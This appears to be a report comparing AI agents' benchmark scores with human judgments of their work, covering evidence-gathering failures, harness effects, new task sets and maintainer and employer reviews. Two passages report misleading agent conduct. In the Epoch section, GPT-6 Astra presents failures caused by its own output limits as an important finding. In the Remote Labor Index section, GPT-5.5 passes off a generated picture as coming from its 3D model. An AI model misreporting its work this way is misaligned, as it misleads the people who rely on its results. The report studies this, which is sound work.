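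Models that judge actions equally well can also differ greatly in how often they complete tasks. On a separate set of 86 judgment questions, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GLM-5.2 in ZCode both scored 97.7%. On tasks with a single action, Claude succeeded 60% of the time and GLM 32%.

Agents that had the necessary evidence rarely took the wrong action. Lin and colleagues ran five models in two harnesses each, with three attempts at every task. On single-action tasks, agents that finished gathering the evidence before acting succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations, and 83% of the time in the other.

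Most failures happened earlier. Depending on the combination, in 37% to 67% of the runs where the agent acted, it did so before it had all the required evidence. On tasks where the agent should investigate and then leave everything unchanged, it stopped investigating too soon in 22% to 63% of runs.

These figures don't prove that agents would succeed over 90% of the time if forced to wait. Agents may finish gathering evidence more often on easy tasks, which they would be more likely to complete anyway. But bad grading doesn't seem to explain the finding. When people reviewed 300 actions, they agreed with the automatic grader 295 times about whether the evidence supported the action.

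Lin and colleagues then tested cause and effect more directly by hiding one decisive record in each of 43 single-action cases. The three agents they tested acted less often, but still went ahead in 47% to 53% of runs. In the fare-change example, this would mean moving the booking without finding out the ticket type.

In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent went ahead, it called the tool that should have returned the hidden record, though not necessarily before acting. Many of these agents may therefore have looked for the evidence, failed to find it and carried on. ToolFailBench would not detect this problem, because its tools always return a value.

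Oddly, agents were more cautious when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record, going ahead in only 14% to 23% of runs. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, but the experiment didn't test this. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

### The same model in a different harness

The choice of harness has no real counterpart on a question-answering test, because the software there does little more than present the question and read the answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* measured the effect of this choice as part of 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000.

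On two of the benchmarks, the same models ran in both a specialized harness, designed for that kind of task, and a general-purpose one. The specialized harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

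The best harness can also depend on the model. In Online Mind2Web, a test of website use, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Running every model in the same harness therefore would not guarantee a fair ranking.

Costs varied even more than accuracy. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. The models' prices account for part of that ninefold difference, but not for the cost gap between the two GAIA runs, which both used Claude Opus 4.

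Higher reasoning settings did not reliably help, giving the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Reasoning produced large gains on the running-total task, where it lets a model write out sums that it would otherwise do in one step, but an agent may also face problems that extra reasoning can't fix, such as a browser that crashes or a missing file. On three benchmarks whose logs the researchers examined, agents met at least one such obstacle in about 40% of failed runs, though it may not always have caused the failure.

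The harness's instructions can contradict the task's. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs agents to return nothing if they can't find the answer, but one harness instructed them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

Newer models are still sensitive to the harness. Lin and colleagues compared each model's success in a harness associated with its own family and in Inspect, a shared one, on the same 570 tasks:

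| Model | Own harness | Inspect | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 56.0% | +4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.9% | 53.5% | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6% | 58.4% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 62.1% | 59.3% | +2.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 35.4% | −6.8 |

Only the differences for DeepSeek and GLM are clearly larger than chance would produce. But a small average difference can hide large changes on individual tasks. Qwen usually succeeded on 75 tasks in its own harness but not in Inspect, and the reverse was true for 59 others. Some of those results would probably change if Qwen repeated the tasks in the same harness.

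Changing the harness can also replace one kind of failure with another. On single-action tasks, GLM acted too early in 66% of its runs in ZCode and 29% in Inspect. But it wrongly took no action in 1% of runs in ZCode and 37% in Inspect, so its success rate hardly changed.

### New tasks with the same tools

Good agent scores may not carry over to new tasks either. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, kept the tools and rules of τ²-bench and generated a new set of tasks for its airline, retail and telecom sections:

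1. Generate possible sequences of tool calls, such as finding a booking, searching for flights and changing the booking. A language model rejects implausible sequences, and a simple statistical model learns from its decisions which calls can sensibly follow which.
2. Group 2,000 of these sequences by similarity and pick one from each group.
3. Have a language model write a customer request and the database records to go with each sequence.
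4. Check that an agent with partial hints can complete the task.
5. Make the task harder without changing the correct sequence of calls, for example by making the customer vague or adding misleading records.

These are the success rates of two agents when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer:

| Section | Gemini 3 Flash, original | Gemini 3 Flash, new | Claude Sonnet 4.6, original | Claude Sonnet 4.6, new |
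|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 72% | 34% | 72% | 64% |
| Retail | 88% | 44% | 67% | 54% |
| Telecom | 90% | 55% | 81% | 72% |

Gemini 3 Flash's scores also fell from 82–94% to 55–61% on the new tasks when GPT-5.2 played the customer. Most other agents' scores fell too, although DeepSeek 3.1's retail score stayed the same in one setting and Qwen-32B's telecom score rose slightly in another.

The airline results show how an agent benchmark can mislead a company choosing between models. Both agents in the table scored 72% on the original tasks, but their scores differed by 30 points on the new ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 tasks.

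The original airline tasks cover a narrow range of work. Their correct solutions average fewer than three tool calls and include only 30 different sequences of calls. Solutions to the new tasks average more than 11 calls, and all 50 sequences are different. Because the new tasks are both longer and more varied, it is hard to tell whether agents struggled with the length or with unfamiliar combinations of calls.

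For Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks, length alone could explain the drop. At a constant failure rate per call, making the tasks four times as long would lower its score from 72% to 27%, below the 34% it got. But the same calculation also gives 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 64%. A constant failure rate also can't explain Gemini's whole drop in retail, where the new tasks are only about twice as long.

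Across the airline and retail tasks, deliberate hardening lowered two agents' success rates by 36% to 55% compared with the plain new tasks. In the plain version of one airline task, the customer gives the booking number and a valid card. In the hardened version, the customer makes the agent find the booking, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50.

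A smaller experiment on AppWorld separates the effects of new tool combinations and hardening more clearly. Four agents completed 84% to 86% of the plain new tasks and 50% to 60% of the hardened versions. Three of them scored higher on the plain new tasks than on a sample of original tasks, and the fourth scored only 1.5 points lower. The original sample had only 24 tasks and each agent attempted each task once, so the comparison is rough. Still, the results give little reason to think that unfamiliar tool combinations alone caused the drop.

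### Separating the causes

These experiments all show that an agent can fail even with access to the knowledge it needs, but not how often missing knowledge causes failure in real work. An agent trying to fix an obscure software bug may not understand the program well enough, and a question-answering test in that subject might predict this failure fairly well.

Poor execution over many steps caused most of the errors on the running-total task, but those errors were worst in models that answered without reasoning. In the 2026 tests of single actions, gathering evidence was a bigger problem than using it. Both matter on longer jobs. On SafeActBench tasks with several linked actions, agents reached at least one action without all the required evidence in 12% to 80% of runs. In 10% to 33% of runs, they completed at least one action but failed the task as a whole. The same run can count toward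 both figures.

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, changing the harness usually changed success rates by a few points, much less than the gap between judging an action and completing the task. The harness can still affect which of two similar models looks better. It can also make an agent more or less likely to act, so some failures to gather evidence may be partly due to the harness.

Adding these effects together would not show how much of the gap between question scores and agent scores each cause explains, because the experiments used different models, tasks and definitions of success, and one cause can make another worse. For example, a model that loses track of what it has checked may act without the evidence it needs.

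Each experiment also gained control by simplifying the work or making it unusual. Sinha and colleagues allowed no tools, and Soni allowed no second attempt. Lin and colleagues required every check on a fixed list, including some that an experienced employee might reasonably skip. Keren and colleagues used customers who were more difficult than most real ones. None of the experiments included goals too loosely defined for a program to check, though real jobs often have them.

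## What happens when people judge the finished work

A program can check whether a bug fix passes its tests, but the people who receive the fix may also care about things the tests don't cover. Researchers have therefore asked the people who would use an agent's work whether they would accept it. Researchers have also built benchmarks from jobs that people had already done or had asked an AI assistant to do.

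### Would the maintainers accept the code?

In March 2026, METR published a comparison between an automatic grader and the human reviewers it replaces. Agents had written bug fixes for SWE-bench Verified, which grades each fix by running hidden tests. METR showed these fixes to four maintainers of the software: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 bugs.

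1. METR took patches by five models, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
2. It put each patch in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the bug.
3. It mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, meaning added to their official code. The maintainers didn't know which patches were which.
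4. The maintainers reviewed each patch much as they would any contribution. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, and checked whether this was fair using the reviews of the 31 failing patches. Those patches covered 27 bugs, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those bugs. The 31 patches weren't a random sample, but their reviews gave little evidence that the tests were failing good patches in these projects.

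The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. Because reviewers differ and standards change, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the bugs, its corrected score is 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the bugs, while the maintainers would have merged its fixes for about 23%, or 34% after the correction. On these averages, the maintainers would not merge about four in ten of the patches that passed, even after the correction. METR summarizes this share as roughly half.

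The correction depends on 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, a wider range than METR's published margin of error, which leaves out this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognized the human patches, since their projects had already merged them, and this could have made the agents look worse. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which could have made the agents look better, since a real project might insist on tests.

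Strictness about finishing touches doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and counted it as a success if it was more than 80% of the way. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the agents' scores by this standard were still only about half their scores on the hidden tests.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't properly fix the bug, some fixed it but broke something else, and others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

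Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the bug. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more successful with maintainers than 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on style, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

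GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of bugs (61 and 63). When METR converted the results to time horizons, the tests gave 39 and 50 minutes, but the maintainers' decisions gave 2 and 8 minutes. These horizons are rough because most SWE-bench bugs take people a similar amount of time to fix. Still, a proxy benchmark such as PACE is designed to predict the test-based score, so even a perfect prediction would miss a difference that appeared only in the maintainers' decisions.

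It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

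METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The study also covers only one harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, it clearly shows the effect of the standard used to judge a patch. The maintainers and the automatic grader judged the same patches, so harder tasks can't explain the gap between their judgments.

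### Would an employer accept the work?

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the models by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for changes, if an employee had submitted it.

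In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The agent could earn credit on a checklist for running the experiment, analyzing the data and writing up the results, but its conclusion would mislead anyone who relied on it.

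None of the work was acceptable, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. A fair count of the staff's work would include such tasks.

### Three tests built from real jobs and requests

METR and Epoch each studied a narrow range of work. Three larger tests cover more of it.

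*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test made up of projects that freelancers had completed for pay. More than 250 experts in fields from finance to engineering contributed projects from their own work to *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026), and many of these projects had taken days or weeks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) based 100 everyday tasks on common types of request, found by sorting more than 10 million messages to personal AI assistants.

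| Test | Tasks | Who judges | What counts as done | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Trained human evaluators | A reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the professional's | No |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 professional tasks, about a tenth of them public | Programs, with a model judging some visual or written results | Full marks | Yes, as a separate score |
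| ShellBench | 100 everyday tasks | A language model for 90 tasks, code for 10 | Every requirement met, including those on safety | No |

Only the Remote Labor Index has people judge the results. The other two take their tasks from real work or real requests but grade them automatically.

### Freelance projects

The median project in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote. A separate Elo rating, based on comparisons between two agents' work, shows progress among agents that complete almost none of the projects.

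Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Chance could account for much of this agreement. When the test came out, even the best agent failed more than 97% of the projects, and two evaluators who each failed 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the highest published score, 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These results date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

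The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. It tuned this judge until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

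The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so it could still be useful for comparing agents. Its errors may come from the same weaknesses that cause agents to fail the projects. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice that the two don't match.

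Models did about as well on projects that took professionals a long time as on shorter ones, whereas METR found that models did worse on longer software tasks. The projects here are so varied that the kind of work probably matters more than the time it takes. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. Within one kind of work, longer projects could still be harder.

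### Professional tasks

In Agents' Last Exam, an agent might have to turn a company's annual report into a structured set of accounts, or lay out a circuit board from a diagram. Programs compare the result with a reference solution that the agent can't see. Many tasks have a gate like those in ExpertCrowd-SWE, such as a requirement that a cutting tool doesn't hit anything along its path.

In the original results from June 2026, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. Its results varied greatly among the benchmark's three overlapping tiers:

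| Tier | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 0.0% | 11.2% |

No agent got above 2.6% in the hardest tier, which is one task out of 38.

Sun and colleagues also traced about three-quarters of the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the agent failed more from a lack of specialist knowledge than from an inability to carry out its plans. If they are right, exam questions about a profession might predict an agent's success in it better than the controlled experiments suggest.

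But an agent can choose the wrong approach even when it knows the right one. About a third of the public tasks are meant for graphical programs, and agents often wrote scripts instead of opening them. They may have known which program a professional would use but avoided it because they are more used to working with text.

### Everyday tasks

ShellBench tasks are closer to what most people would ask of an assistant. Each agent works with a large collection of emails, calendars, receipts and other files, some out of date. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses, for 53,100 graded attempts. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. Given three attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%.

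One task shows how strict the grading is. A user wants a restaurant where four friends can meet after work, one that suits their budgets, allergies and travel times. One restaurant is listed as open on its saved web page, but according to an email, it has a private party that evening. The user also asks which files settled the budget and timing questions. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent didn't name the right files.

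Those agents left out something the user had asked for, but the friends would still have had a good dinner. A grader that scores this the same as sending them to a closed restaurant measures something narrower than usefulness. Koc and colleagues also rescored the attempts without the requirements on naming sources and handling outdated information. The order of the models barely changed, but GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 74.7%, and that of the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, doubled from 18.8% to 38.4%.

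The automatic judge also makes errors. In a sample of 278 decisions on individual requirements, people agreed with the judge on 89.9%. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes, but only 64 of its 80 failures. Because one failed requirement fails the whole task, these wrong rejections could lower scores noticeably. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested.

The choice of harness made little difference on average, with mean scores between 42.9% and 45.2%. It mattered more for some models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 53.2% in Claude Code and between 62.6% and 64.7% in the other four harnesses.

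### Are the tests just hard?

A low score on one of these tests doesn't by itself show that models are worse at jobs than at answering questions, because the test may just be hard. In June, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but completed 23.3% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that run on Linux. Both are agent tests, so the difference between questions and tasks can't explain the gap of almost 60 points.

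The near-zero scores in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam are especially weak evidence because they partly reflect how Sun and colleagues grouped the tasks. They describe that tier as the hardest workflows, on which most agents score 0%.

It would be better to give the same models both kinds of test and compare their results with people's. We can do this roughly for Claude Fable 5. It scored 92.6% on GPQA Diamond, and experts in the relevant field scored 65%, though on the full GPQA set. This suggests that the model is at least as good as those experts at the Diamond questions. On the Remote Labor Index, however, evaluators judged its work to be as good as the professional's on only 15.8% of projects.

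The Remote Labor Index also overstates human performance, because it counts each professional's own work as a success by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always satisfy the evaluators. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches on a second look. Even if freelancers succeeded only 68% of the time, Fable 5 would still succeed less than a quarter as often.

Relative to people, Fable 5 seems to be worse at finishing jobs than at answering questions. The comparison can't show why, because GPQA is about science, while many of the freelance projects involve 3D design, video or sound. Fable 5 might also do badly on exam questions about those trades.

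### Why real jobs are a fair target

One reply to the objection is that people want agents to do real jobs, so the difficulty of those jobs isn't arbitrary. The share of paid projects that a client would accept from an agent is useful to know even without a QA score for comparison.

This reply works best for the Remote Labor Index, which started with 550 projects and kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These criteria don't depend on how well AI does. The reply works less well for ShellBench, which had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 attempt draft tasks as part of a review that considered difficulty. ShellBench's requests resemble real ones, but its misleading files were written for the test.

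*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with classifications of human work and found that agent development is concentrated in different areas from most labor and economic value. A model could therefore improve on popular agent tests without becoming much more useful to most workers, which is another reason to base tests on real jobs.

Still, no sample of projects covers all real work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that require talking to clients, including customer service, so it has no task like the fare change. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a very high score wouldn't show that an agent could take over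 a whole profession.

The tests also rank models differently. Claude Fable 5 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5 but slightly fewer tasks in the original Agents' Last Exam results (22.0% against 24.0%), even though Claude Fable 5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on both tests. A model that does well on one kind of real work may not do well on another, so some of the difference between QA and agent rankings may have little to do with the question format.

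### How quickly the scores have risen

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score was more than six times as high.

Better models are only part of the reason. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The update raised the limit to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents in the update had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work and sent it back for changes. Without scores for the older models in the new setup, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

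Scores on Agents' Last Exam have also risen quickly. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard for the earlier version of the test, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% on 147 public tasks, up from 24.0% for Codex with GPT-5.5 in June on nearly the same number of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers the current 122-task version, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9%, or 77.4% with partial credit. Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark.

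Part of the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% comes from the change of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex both times, scored 34.2% on the earlier version and 42.6% on the current one. If other agents gained a similar amount, the change would account for about eight of the 22 points. The remaining 14 points would still be a large improvement in less than six months.
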